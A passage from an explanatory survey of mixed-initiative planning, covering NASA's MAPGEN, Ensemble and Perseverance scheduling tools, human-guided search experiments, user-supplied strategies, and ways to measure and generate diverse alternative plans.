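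Starting the drive at 12:00 and the photographs at 13:45 would also have been legal, but it would have changed more of the plan. MAPGEN tries to pick the legal plan closest to what the user had before, an approach called minimal perturbation. It compares candidates with a reference schedule, a list of preferred times that it updates as the plan changes. The reference schedule doesn't have to be legal, so a user can sketch an arrangement that breaks some constraints and ask the program to turn it into a legal plan close to the sketch.

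A constrained move can't put the calibration after the drive, because it keeps the planner's chosen order, so moving the calibration later pushes the drive later too. To change the order, the user needs a super-move, which temporarily lifts it. Bresina and colleagues describe this as a small replanning operation. MAPGEN takes the calibration out of the plan and, when the user drops it at 14:00, searches for a plan with the calibration as close to that time as possible. If the search fails, the plan stays as it was.

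### Detecting a contradiction

Now suppose an engineer adds that the instrument will be too cold to calibrate before 11:15. Let $z$ stand for 10:00, and let $c$ and $d$ be the start times of the calibration and the drive, all in minutes. The new constraint, the planner's ordering and the drive's deadline become:

$$z - c \le -75, \qquad c - d \le -60, \qquad d - z \le 120$$

Adding the three constraints gives 0 ≤ −15, because every term on the left cancels. That inequality is false, so no set of times can satisfy all three constraints.

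The same test works for a simple temporal network of any size, which is consistent exactly when no closed loop of constraints adds up to a negative number. MAPGEN's planning component can check for negative loops with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, whose running time grows at most in proportion to the number of time points times the number of constraints. That is fast enough to run while a user is editing.

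The three constraints form a nogood, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. One of them is the ordering, which no person had requested. If the drive goes first, it can run from 10:00 to 11:30 and the calibration can follow, so the engineer's new constraint is compatible with the deadline. A user who doesn't know that the planner chose the order might give up the new constraint or the deadline unnecessarily.

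### Plan all, plan selected, place selected

MAPGEN offered three commands for building a plan, which differed in how much they left to the program. Requests that weren't yet in the plan were held in a list called the hopper.

| Command | What the user decided | What the planner decided |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | The requests and their priorities | Which observations to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Which observations to add next | How to fit them into the existing plan |
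| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The exact time, as close as possible to the user's choice |

All three had to produce results quickly. The planner dropped an activity and moved on if fitting it in took more effort than its priority allowed, so it could leave out an observation that would have fitted.

"Plan all" was closest to what planning researchers usually build. Its plans were near-optimal by its own measure, the number of science observations, but the staff rarely used it. One reason Bresina and colleagues give is that the plans had no intuitive structure, so the human planner struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. Early user tests had already shown that people couldn't analyse a complete automatic plan in the time available.

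The other reason was that the plans were often worse by criteria that weren't encoded in the planner. When some requests had to be dropped, scientists cared about which combination of cuts would do the least harm. Staff also cared about how the rover's energy use varied over the day and how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. The developers thought it infeasible to encode all this knowledge and use it effectively.

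Users often chose "plan selected goals" instead. They added a few observations, looked at the result, adjusted it and added more, so they had a complete plan ready at almost any time. According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating this produced a result similar to that of "plan all". If so, much of the benefit must have come from following the plan as it grew, since someone who has seen each observation added can explain why it is there.

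This is the developers' account, without counts of how often people used each command or ratings of the finished plans. It also isn't enough to separate the two reasons. The staff might have accepted strange-looking plans if the planner had known all their preferences, or they might have rejected even excellent plans that they couldn't defend.

MAPGEN enforced constraints continuously in the background, but a person started every step of plan construction, and the software never prompted users for help. It still counts as mixed-initiative planning under the 2005 definition because the users and the software did different work on the same plan.

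### What the developers wanted to fix

Of the shortcomings Bresina and colleagues listed in MAPGEN, they thought the clearest lesson was that the program needed to give better explanations, especially when it couldn't insert an activity or move it past a limit. It could display a nogood, a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together. The human planners found this useful when they edited constraints in the Constraint Editor, a separate tool that dealt only with whole activities and left out the automated planner's ordering decisions. During plan construction, however, a nogood could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers looked at them, to debug the software.

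The length came partly from people and the program building the plan together. When a user added an activity, its constraints might contradict ordering decisions the planner had made before those constraints applied. The planner also divided each activity into smaller steps, and its ordering decisions could involve those steps, so a contradiction might run through a long chain of steps, durations and orderings.

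The developers worked on compressing these chains:

1. Where the steps inside an activity matter only because they determine its length, replace them with the activity's duration.
2. Merge runs of durations and scientists' own constraints into single items, because the human planner should already know these.

In examples from the mission, the two steps typically cut a nogood to about a tenth of its length. A nogood of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items left, which is a lot to read before a meeting. Bresina and colleagues also suggested replacing long detours through the planner's ordering decisions with one summary statement. Because a summary might itself be baffling, they wanted users to be able to expand each item. This was work in progress, and they reported no trial with rover staff.

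Another shortcoming was that users couldn't state timing preferences, such as spacing images as widely as possible or taking a spectrometer reading as close to noon as possible. The reference schedule offered a limited way to express preferred start times. Otherwise, users had to tighten and loosen hard constraints until the plan looked right, which took too long. The team was adding support for preferences, along with the rules for combining them that Morris and colleagues had compared.

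Users also wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. People often rearrange a crowded calendar this way, putting the new appointment where it belongs and then moving whatever was there. MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan consistent because it couldn't calculate the permitted ranges otherwise. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on again, but never got the chance to implement it.

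Users also wanted to lock part of a plan against changes and to ask what they would have to remove to allow a longer drive. The developers thought it would help to offer users qualitatively different plans.

### Phoenix and Curiosity make the planner an adviser

NASA's next planning tools dealt with inconsistent plans first. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes a design for the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover. The design drew on work by human-computer interaction specialists who had studied Spirit and Opportunity's operations for ninety days.

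They noticed that people settled much of the plan by negotiation. Scientists traded time on the rover with one another, and staff could authorise exceptions to operating rules. The agreed plan might therefore violate the domain model, and forcing it to be consistent would then be a mistake. Users also found it disconcerting when activities moved around for no apparent reason, even if the program was correcting a violation.

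In the new design, the user could put an activity almost anywhere. The planner listed the violations and tried to explain their causes, but did not fix them until the user selected "Fix Violations". It then moved or removed activities and marked the ones it had moved. The user could undo all of these changes. Aghevli and colleagues wrote before either spacecraft had flown, so their paper shows what the designers intended, but not how often anyone used the command.

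The Phoenix team used the resulting tool during its Mars mission. In NASA Ames' *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team*, a staff member adds an observation at the robotic arm team's request, positions it and checks its resource use, all within seconds. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of Curiosity's planned ground system.

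Curiosity's staff nevertheless had less automation than their predecessors. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) says that Spirit and Opportunity's mission was the only earlier NASA rover mission to use automated scheduling of this kind. On the others, people built the schedule and checked it against the constraints by hand. They also left generous margins, and Curiosity's activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. Because the ground team had fixed the start times in advance, the rover sat idle until the next activity began.

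### Perseverance and shorter explanations

The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, brought automated scheduling back. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the web application of the same name, where the rover's staff edit a shared plan. COCPIT has a temporal constraint network like MAPGEN's, but it displays warnings when constraints contradict each other. Users can also give an activity a preferred start time within its permitted window, though the scheduler doesn't guarantee it. This would let them request the spectrometer reading near noon, but not the spacing between images, because that depends on the images' times relative to each other.

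A scheduler called Copilot then sets the exact time of each activity. It places activities one by one in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. It also adds the periods when the computer must be awake and the heating that instruments and motors need before use. If an activity doesn't fit, Copilot leaves it out, and a companion tool called Crosscheck looks for the reason.

Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in scheduling at which the activity would have failed. If the activity is fortieth in line, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with it moved up to about twentieth. If it now fits, something after that position must have blocked it. If not, the cause lies earlier. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until one step remains.

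It then compares the periods that each type of constraint permits at that step. If every type permits some period by itself, it checks the types in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no period in common. For example, an activity may have to finish by noon but also follow a drive that ends at 13:00. The user can then extend the deadline or move the drive.

In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never needed a combination of more than three constraints to explain a failed placement. That count isn't comparable to the hundreds of constraints in a MAPGEN nogood. Crosscheck first merges all constraints of the same type, and there are only seven types, so it could never report more than seven. It also explains one failed placement with the earlier activities already in position, whereas a MAPGEN nogood had to trace a contradiction through the whole network. Much of the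 reduction therefore comes from solving a smaller problem.

That question makes sense because Copilot's scheduling method is simple. It never reconsiders a placement, so each failure happens at an identifiable step. The designers chose this method to make Copilot behave like a scheduler that would later run on the rover, where the available computing power is several thousand times less than a typical laptop's, rather than to make failures easier to explain. However, Copilot can leave out an activity that a more thorough search would have fitted in.

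The explanations seem to have helped. The developers held weekly sessions with the intended users during development, and people could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change. Some of the vocabulary confused users without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. Agrawal and colleagues report no success rates or comparison with staff working without the tool.

### Handing over the clock

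At first, Perseverance's staff set an exact time for each high-level block of activities, and Copilot checked those times and worked out the rover's heating and waking hours. Constraint-based planning, in which people supply time windows and dependencies and the scheduler picks the times, began only in August 2023 (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024, *Simple Planner on Mars2020*).

In October 2023 the mission moved the scheduling to the rover itself. Staff now send a flexible plan, and the onboard planner revises the schedule during the day. The rover can drive early if its motors warm up early, and it can go to sleep to save energy if an activity fails. After two failed attempts to collect rock samples, this saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge each time, so the team could try again the next sol without first needing a sol to recharge.

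Deliz and colleagues point out that nobody can intervene in the final schedule before the rover carries it out. A person defended every MAPGEN plan before it went to Mars, so the onboard planner has more authority than MAPGEN had, but over fewer decisions. "Plan all" chose which observations to make, whereas Perseverance's staff still decide which activities are mandatory. The onboard planner mostly decides when to perform them, within limits people set. Instrument teams can narrow those limits for observations where timing matters. Staff can also mark activities as optional, and the rover performs them only if it has time and energy left.

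Letting the machine set the timing can improve the science as well as save energy. Moffi and colleagues mention a film of dust devils that ran two hours earlier than planned, which turned out to be a better time to catch them. This was luck, because nobody had encoded a preference for the earlier time. The same freedom could move another observation to a worse time.

The staff have used the system daily for two years, which is strong evidence that they accept it. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 the system had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, and that no fault had forced a return to the old method. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of optional activities succeeded, which added about 7.7% to the activities staff had directly ordered. These figures come from the team that built the system and don't include a side-by-side comparison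 with the old method.

They had good reason to, because the team had turned plans the rover had already executed into test cases, run three trials on Mars and trained more than 150 staff before the first operational use. Moffi and colleagues stress that the onboard planner isn't optimal. Its designers targeted the largest sources of wasted time and deliberately did not pursue smaller gains.

JPL has since begun to automate the choice of route, which was not part of MAPGEN's daily activity planning. *NASA JPL Unveils Rover Operations Center for Future Missions* (2026) reports that the Perseverance team used generative AI for the first time to create the rover's routes. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the longer-term aim is kilometre-scale drives with less work for operators.

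## How can a user guide the planner's search?

The Mars rover staff influenced MAPGEN mainly by choosing what to ask it to add, and left the search for a legal plan to the program. Around 2000, researchers at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories developed a framework called human-guided search (HuGS), which let users steer the search itself. They wanted to know whether a person watching a local search could help it find better solutions than it would find alone.

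### Moving, searching and going back

HuGS always shows one complete solution, such as a map with a truck's current route. In their 2009 survey of the project, Klau and colleagues list three things a user can do with it:

- Change the solution by hand, for example by removing a customer from the route.
- Start a search from the current solution, watch its progress and halt it. The screen shows the best score so far and how long ago the search found it.
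- Go back to an earlier solution, or to one that the program computed before the session.

Users need an easy way to return to an earlier solution, because most attempts to improve a good one fail.

Users can also focus the search on part of the solution. This helps because the simplest HuGS algorithm tries each move on its own, then every combination of two moves, then every combination of three. With 100 possible moves, there are 161,700 combinations of three. If the user rules out half the moves, 19,600 combinations remain, and searching them takes about an eighth of the time.

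### High, medium and low mobility

The user focuses the search by setting the mobility of each element of the problem, such as a customer, to high, medium or low. The search can only make moves that operate on a high-mobility element and don't alter any low-mobility element. It can shift a medium-mobility element only to make room for a high-mobility one.

Suppose seven elements are arranged in order from 1 to 7, and the only move is to swap two neighbours. The user gives element 3 low mobility, elements 5 and 6 medium mobility, and the rest high mobility.

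Element 3 can't move, so no other element can cross it. Elements 1 and 2 stay on its left, where they have two possible orders. Elements 4, 5, 6 and 7 stay on its right, where they would normally have 24. But 5 and 6 can't swap with each other, because neither has high mobility, so 5 always comes before 6. That leaves half of the 24 orders. The total is:

$$2! \times \frac{4!}{2} = 2 \times 12 = 24$$

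Without mobilities there would be 7! = 5,040 orders. Klau and colleagues give the reduced total as 12, but that counts only the right-hand group. On either count, three settings remove more than 99% of the possible orders. The best order may be among those removed. For example, if element 3 belongs at the end, the search can't put it there until the user unfreezes it.

### Tabu search with mobilities

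Exhaustive search works poorly when an improvement takes many moves. Tabu search deals with this by always taking the best available move, even if it makes the solution worse, and temporarily forbidding moves that would undo it. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) presents a version that uses mobilities to forbid moves. After each move, the high-mobility elements it altered drop to medium mobility for a set number of rounds.

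In the delivery problem, ordinary local search got stuck at the 40-minute plan "bookshop, clinic, school". Tabu search with a memory of one round can continue:

| Move | New order of stops | Driving time | Medium mobility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bookshop, clinic, school | 40 min | None |
| Swap clinic and school | Bookshop, school, clinic | 50 min | Clinic, school |
| Swap bookshop and school | School, bookshop, clinic | 40 min | Bookshop, school |
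| Swap bookshop and clinic | School, clinic, bookshop | 35 min | Bookshop, clinic |

After the first swap, the clinic and the school both have medium mobility, so they can't swap back. The only permitted move involves the bookshop, and it leads towards the best plan. The other swap available at the start was equally good and also leads to the 35-minute plan in three moves. The program saves the best solution it has found, so a bad move only wastes time.

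Another rule stops the search from reworking the same few elements. The program ranks elements by how often it has altered them and calculates a diversity score, which measures how much its recent moves have involved rarely altered elements. If the score falls below a threshold between 0 and 1, the program gives the frequently altered elements medium mobility for one round, so that the next move has to start from a rarely altered one. In a graph-drawing task, where the aim is to arrange points so that few connecting lines cross, five minutes of unguided search left an average of 85 crossings at a threshold of 0, 38 at 0.8 and 43 at 0.9.

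The researchers first used a weight to balance the cost of a solution against the novelty of a move, as many automatic tabu programs do. Users had trouble understanding the weight, but they easily understood the threshold. They could also watch the search change the same colour-coded mobilities that they set themselves.

### Ten guided minutes

In the main experiment, Klau and colleagues used the graph-drawing task, called Crossing, and Delivery, in which one truck has to deliver as many packages as possible to 300 customers without exceeding a maximum distance. Four students worked on each task after two to four hours of training. Each student guided the tabu search on five problems for ten minutes each, which gave 20 trials per task. The program also ran on the same problems without guidance for two and a half hours.

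On average, the unguided search needed 61 minutes in Delivery and 79 in Crossing to match the results of ten minutes of guided search. The students also guided the exhaustive search in separate trials. Unguided tabu search matched those results after 29 minutes in Delivery and 25 in Crossing, so the algorithm's quality mattered as well as the guidance.

The averages hide a good deal of variation:

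| Length of unguided search | Delivery: guided better / worse | Crossing: guided better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 min | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 min | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 min | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

In Delivery, the unguided search had surpassed the student's result within 20 minutes in half the trials, but a few slow trials raised the average to 61 minutes. In Crossing, it still hadn't matched nine of the 20 guided results after 150 minutes, so the true average may be higher than 79 minutes.

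But in Crossing, guided search lost by larger margins than it won by. Against 150 unguided minutes, its average win was 2.3 crossings and its average loss 6.9. Against 20 unguided minutes, it won 11 trials by an average of 2.64 crossings (about 29 in total) and lost six by an average of 5.67 (about 34 in total). The unguided drawings therefore had slightly fewer crossings overall, even though guided search won more often.

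Tabu search was also a weaker automatic baseline than a set of standard graph-drawing programs on the Crossing problems. The programs averaged 36.6 crossings, while five minutes of unguided tabu search averaged 37.9 at its best setting. The optimum was 33.1.

Klau and colleagues wanted to show that some people can guide a search, and didn't claim that everyone could. Some of their students consistently did better than others.

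The 2009 survey also describes an earlier vehicle-routing system that offered only exhaustive search. After 90 minutes of automatic preparation and 90 minutes of user guidance, it needed an average of 11.88 vehicles to serve all customers in a set of benchmark problems. Without guidance, the same search needed 12.06 after 20 hours. Guidance made a weak algorithm competitive with specialised ones. The guided result equalled the best average that any single algorithm had achieved by 1999, although the best known solutions to the individual problems averaged 11.5.

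Improvements were much smaller when the starting solution was already good. In another experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, spent half an hour on larger problems that the computer had already worked on for five hours. In a factory scheduling task, they cut the finishing time from 958 to 952.3, compared with 954 after ten more hours of unguided search. In Crossing, the ten extra hours of unguided search gave a slightly better result than the users did, 250.8 crossings compared with 251.1.

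All these experiments scored solutions by the program's own objective function, so they measured only how much users helped with the search. HuGS was also meant to let people apply knowledge that they couldn't put into the objective, and the scores can't show whether it achieved this.

### What people saw that the search missed

Users looked for combinations of moves that the program wouldn't consider together. Suppose a truck makes a 40 km detour to a village where eight customers want five packages each. Dropping one customer loses five packages and saves perhaps 1 km, because the truck still has to visit the village. Dropping all eight loses 40 packages but frees more than 40 km, which may be enough to deliver 60 packages elsewhere. A person can spot the detour immediately on a map, but a search that drops one customer at a time can miss this improvement because every intermediate step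 appears to make the plan worse.

In Delivery, users would remove such a cluster, give its customers low mobility so that the search couldn't put them back, and restart the search. Most of these attempts failed, but a series of them often produced a new best solution. Efficient users planned the next attempt while the computer worked on the current one. In the ten-minute trials, it also helped to leave the search alone for the first minute or two, when it usually made its biggest improvements.

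Packing rectangles into a strip suited people even better. A common heuristic takes the rectangles in some order and places each as low and then as far left as it will go. Klau and colleagues ran an improved version for two hours on each of 15 problems and came within 3.3% to 4.3% of the optimum on average. Users then got one percentage point closer in about 15 minutes. The comparison wasn't quite even, because users knew what score they had to beat. Still, they often produced packings that the heuristic couldn't have reached from any order of rectangles, however long it ran.

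In protein folding, by contrast, users found the search difficult to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. They worked on a simplified version of the problem, in which the user has to fold a chain on a grid so that certain units end up next to each other.

### Focusing, finding targets and stopping

Because a person guiding HuGS does several jobs at once, the overall results can't show which ones they do well. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) therefore tested three of these jobs separately in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, using vehicle routes with 100 customers. Their three participants were software professionals and computer science graduate students who had already used the system for at least eight hours.

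In the focusing task, participants set the mobilities and the program searched for two minutes. For the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three participants' searches did better than an unrestricted search. By the end, only one participant's searches were still ahead. A narrow focus seems to help the search find the easy improvements in one area quickly, but then hinder it from finding more. Scott and colleagues suggest that a program could gradually relax the user's focus, or encourage shorter searches.

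The participants often chose different areas. On one schedule all three gave the same mobility to 86% of the customers, but on another they agreed on none. In a follow-up, two novices each did about 40 trials after two hours of training. Their focused searches improved 68% of the schedules, compared with 56% for unrestricted search. In more than half the cases, though, one novice did far better than the other. Several people, or several attempts by one person, might therefore find more improvements than a single careful attempt. One novice's results also got worse towards the end of each day, when he reported feeling tired.

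In another task, participants had to pick out customers whose reassignment, in pairs or in threes, could improve the schedule. About 11% of all customers qualified. The shares of each participant's picks that qualified were 16%, 19% and 9%, so even the best participant was usually wrong, and one did worse than random guessing. The participants found the task very frustrating, and one remarked that this was what the computer was good at. People could apparently judge which region of a map deserved attention, but not which customer in it to move.

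The participants did best at deciding when to stop the search. They watched a progress report and stopped when they thought the search had made most of its gains. On average, they stopped after about 57 seconds and obtained 74% to 81% of the improvement that the full two minutes would have brought. A fixed limit of 60 seconds would have obtained 68%, and reaching 80% would have required a fixed limit of 90 seconds.

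That is good judgement, but a program could perhaps do the same. The comparison included only fixed and random stopping times, not a simple rule such as "stop after 20 seconds without an improvement", which would have used the same progress report. Scott and colleagues similarly suggest that computers might one day automate whatever strategy people use for focusing. With three participants and nine or ten trials per task, the results are only a first indication.

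### When the plan no longer fits on the screen

To guide a search by eye, a user needs a picture of the whole solution. In *A Case Study in Large-Scale Interactive Optimization*, Chimani, Lesh and colleagues (2004) applied HuGS without such a picture to a year of cargo flights, with 69 aircraft, 13 airports and more than 3,600 delivery requests. The prospective customer planned these flights by hand and had turned down a fully automatic system because it wanted more control.

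A view of the whole year could show roughly where problems remained, but it was too coarse for editing, so users could edit the schedule only in a view of up to ten days. They then had difficulty keeping track of both the part of the schedule on the screen and the part the search was allowed to change. The developers solved this by making the two parts the same, so the search changed only what the user could see.

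This suited the flight schedule because each delivery had to take place in the week before its deadline, so a view of several days could include most of the places where a request might go. This approach would work less well for a problem with long-range connections, because the search would miss any improvement that depended on changing two distant parts together.

The developers also used mobilities to protect manual changes. When a user moved a request to another day, the program gave it low mobility, so the next search had to repair any resulting conflict without moving the request back. Chimani and colleagues report what they learned from building the system but do not report a user trial.

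### Giving the planner a strategy

Mobilities require the user to point at parts of an existing solution. A user can also give a planner general advice, such as "use the large plane as much as possible", before it has produced anything. Myers's Advisable Planner of 1996 was meant to take such advice, but Myers did not test how much it helped. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) later applied the idea to assistants that also carry out tasks. It distinguishes the task the user delegates from advice, which is the user's guidance and preferences about how to do that task.

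Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, tested whether a planner can benefit from advice. They gave 36 people, mostly students, two standard planning problems each. One involved flying passengers between cities, and the other involved assigning satellites to observe targets in space. Participants had 30 minutes to write a strategy and produce their own plan. Two experimenters then translated the strategies into PDDL.

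For example, one participant had tried to get every passenger to meet in city 2. The experimenters encoded this as a preference that at some moment all the passengers should be there. They avoided hard constraints because a bad strategy could then have made the problem unsolvable. Instead, the planner minimised

$$\sum_i c(a_i) + \sum_{p\ \text{unmet}} \lambda(p)$$

where $c(a_i)$ is the cost of each action and $\lambda(p)$ is a penalty for each preference $p$ that the plan fails to meet. The penalties for one strategy added up to 20% of the estimated cost of the problem. Afterwards, Kim and colleagues removed the penalties and compared the plans on their original cost. If a strategy led to a cheaper plan, it had helped the planner search, because the planner could have found that plan without it.

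Each participant worked on one of three versions of the problems. The basic version counted actions, another added quantities such as fuel, and another added durations. The planners had 30 minutes of computing time. Lower costs are better:

| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | Participants' own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, basic | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Passengers, quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
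| Passengers, durations | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, basic | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, durations | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6% for the four problems with quantities or durations, where the gains were statistically significant. The average across all six problems is about 8%. In the basic satellite problem, the planner had already found an optimal plan, so advice could not improve the result and could make it worse, though four of the ten strategies still led to an optimal plan.

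More surprisingly, the last column shows that in five of the six problems, the participants' own plans had a lower average cost than those the planner made with their advice. In one problem, they cost half as much. The strategies evidently left out much of what the participants knew about solving the problems. A planner that improved the participant's own plan, as HuGS does, would have had a better starting point.

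There are still reasons to ask users only for a strategy. Participants spent about six minutes on their strategies and another twelve on their plans, and six of the 72 plans were invalid. Kim and colleagues also chose problems that a person could solve in half an hour. Nobody could write the whole plan by hand for much larger problems, though the researchers suspect that people's strategies might get worse on those too.

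Translating the strategies for the planner was another bottleneck. The experimenters could encode only 53 of the 72 strategies, and each took them about three minutes. Language models can probably do much of this work now, given how well they translated the game testers' goals for Balyo and colleagues. But 15 of the 53 strategies needed something that the domain model didn't record, such as the number of times a satellite had been calibrated, so a translator would also have to extend the domain model. Many of the 19 strategies that the experimenters couldn't encode were vague. For example, a planner can't use "Pass by any bottlenecks" until somebody defines "bottleneck", although a language model could at least prompt the user for a definition.

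### Changing the goal instead

Sometimes the user can achieve more by changing the plan's requirements than by guiding the search. In the delivery problem, no guidance can produce a plan shorter than 50 minutes as long as the medicine has to reach the clinic by 9:20. But if the dispatcher phones the clinic and learns that 9:25 is acceptable, the planner can use the 35-minute plan.

In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) argue that a planning program should present planning to users in terms of goals. Users shouldn't have to think about the search through possible actions that the planner may perform internally. In their interface, users set goals on a visual display, assign resources to them, and adjust the goals as conditions change until they fit the available resources. Many users did better with this interface than with one that presented planning as search.

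People are likely to have the knowledge that this kind of guidance requires. A dispatcher may know nothing about search algorithms but can find out whether the clinic can wait five minutes.

Relaxing a goal, however, can make the user give up something unnecessarily. A user who sees no good plan may relax a goal when the problem is that the planner hasn't searched well enough. If the program had missed the 50-minute plan and shown only the 55-minute one, the dispatcher might have asked the clinic to wait for a 20-minute saving, when the true saving was 15. Guiding the search doesn't carry this risk, though it can waste the user's time.

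### Does guidance still help?

The HuGS experiments ran unoptimised code on a 1,000 MHz computer, so their time comparisons are a poor guide to performance on current machines. A computer ten times as fast would finish 61 minutes of unguided search in about six, while a person would still need time to look at the map and think. But the guided search would also run faster, so the advantage of guidance could shrink or grow.

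Algorithms have changed more fundamentally. Large neighbourhood search, now a standard method in vehicle routing, removes a group of customers from the routes and reinserts them, in better places if possible. HuGS users also removed whole clusters at once, but a program can repeat this thousands of times.

The HuGS researchers had already begun turning human insight into automatic methods. While watching one of their packing programs, they noticed that it kept exploring arrangements whose gaps already ruled out a good result. They added rules to detect such arrangements, and the program then solved problems with 25 rectangles in 96 seconds on average. For protein folding, they designed a manual move in which the user drags one unit of the chain and the rest follows. Users couldn't guide the search well, but when the automatic search used the same move, it found better solutions than anyone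 had reported for the three longest benchmark chains. For one chain, researchers had conjectured a minimum energy of −52, and the program reached −53.

If a person's search trick works repeatedly, programmers can eventually build it into the planner. On any well-studied problem, a person's help with the search is therefore a temporary advantage. It may last longer on new or unusual problems, where nobody has yet worked out the tricks.

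In *SailSearch* (2026), language-model agents do the searching, developing methods and test cases for hard optimisation problems, while a person comments on their work. Most of the person's corrections concerned objectives, standards of evidence and the use of computing time, and fewer were technical suggestions. The person required one set of test cases to be hard for both local search and CPLEX, a commercial solver. CPLEX solved one within seconds, which ruled out the method that had generated it. On another problem, the person asked whether a long preparatory calculation was worth the time it took. The agent measured this and developed a schedule that starts with quick searches and adds more of the calculation as they proceed.

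The question about computing time resembles the stopping task, in which Scott and colleagues' participants did best, but here the person only had to ask the question and the agent worked out the answer. We can't tell from a record of corrections how much worse the agent would have done without them, but the record suggests that people now intervene more to say what the search should achieve than where it should look.

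*Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) deals with railway locomotive schedules, which a planner can change only in separate, all-or-nothing steps. The program ranks the possible changes and simulates the effect of each one the user makes. This reverses the roles in HuGS, where the user chose a promising area and the program looked for moves. The reversal seems sensible, given how badly people did at picking out individual customers.

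*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) describes a way for designers to guide an optimiser in ordinary language. It argues that leaving everything to the system is computationally efficient but often ignores the designer's intuition and experience. *LAPPI* (2025) uses a language model to help turn users' preferences into an optimisation problem. In interactive systems of this kind, users guide the search by changing the problem. After each round of feedback, the system revises the weights or constraints and solves the problem again.

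*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a method that needs even less input from the user. The program shows one route from the Pareto front, and the user names the criterion to improve. The program then searches only where any result is guaranteed to be better on that criterion, and it records the regions it has ruled out.

In the delivery problem, the program might begin with the 35-minute round, which reaches the clinic at 9:25. If the dispatcher asks for the medicine to arrive sooner, the program looks only at plans that reach the clinic before then and returns the 50-minute round. If the dispatcher asks again, the program finds no plan, because even driving straight to the clinic takes until 9:20. The dispatcher has directed the search without needing to know how it works.

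## How should a planner present alternatives?

A dispatcher who sees one route at a time has to spot what is wrong with it before asking for a better one. A planner can instead show several plans side by side. If it picks the ones with the best scores, they will often be almost identical.

### Why the best plans look alike

Suppose the van carries three parcels for each of its three stops. The driver can hand over the parcels at each stop in six orders, so each route has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions that take equally long. The 216 best plans all follow the 35-minute round, and the first different route ranks 217th. If the depot has a second, identical van, that route drops to 433rd.

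Zero-cost actions can make the number of alternative plans infinite. If the driver can take a parcel back and hand it over again in no time, the 35-minute round has infinitely many versions. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out that any loop of zero-cost actions has the same effect.

Duplicate plans arise because the domain model distinguishes between actions that the user wouldn't. Even without duplicates, many of the next-best plans closely resemble the best one, because a small change to a good plan usually makes it only slightly worse.

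### Measuring the distance between two plans

To avoid near copies, a planner needs a measure of how much two plans differ. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, define three. The simplest compares the sets of actions $A(p)$ and $A(q)$ in plans $p$ and $q$:

$$\delta_A(p,q) = 1 - \frac{|A(p) \cap A(q)|}{|A(p) \cup A(q)|}$$

The fraction is the number of actions the plans share divided by the number of distinct actions across both plans. A distance of 0 means the plans contain the same actions, and a distance of 1 means they share none.

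Here are three plans for the original problem, with one parcel per stop and two identical vans. Each plan has six actions (three drives and three handovers), and every action names the van.

| Plan | Van | Order of stops |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | School, clinic, bookshop |
| Q | 1 | School, bookshop, clinic |
| R | 2 | School, clinic, bookshop |

P and Q share four actions: the drive to the school and the three handovers. Together they contain eight different actions, so their distance is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. P and R contain 12 different actions and share none, because P uses van 1 throughout and R uses van 2, so their distance is 1 − 0/12 = 1. The distance between Q and R is also 1.

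This measure gives P and R the maximum distance, although a dispatcher would call them the same plan. It does give a distance of 0 to plans that differ only in the order of handovers at a stop. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) identifies swapped resources as a general weakness of the available measures and proposes two new measures that catch some of these cases.

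Another measure compares the states the plans pass through, such as where the van is and which parcels it still holds. It computes the same kind of ratio for the two plans' first states, their second states and so on, then averages the ratios. The last measure compares causal links, in which one action brings about something another action needs. For example, driving to the clinic makes the handover there possible.

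The measures can give different distances for the same two plans. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans share no actions, so their action distance is 1. Their state distance is 0.72 if the extra steps of the longer plan count as completely different, but 0.5 if the shorter plan counts as waiting in its final state. The action measure requires only the plans, the state measure requires a simulation of each plan, and the causal measure requires the domain model.

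All three rest on an assumption that Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly: a user is less likely to consider plans equally good if their basic elements differ. This is plausible on average, but it can fail, as the example of the two vans shows.

### Three ways to generate a set

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k planning | No plan outside the set scores better than a plan in it | The set may consist of near copies |
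| Diverse planning | Any two plans are at least a chosen distance apart | Longer searches, and possibly worse plans |
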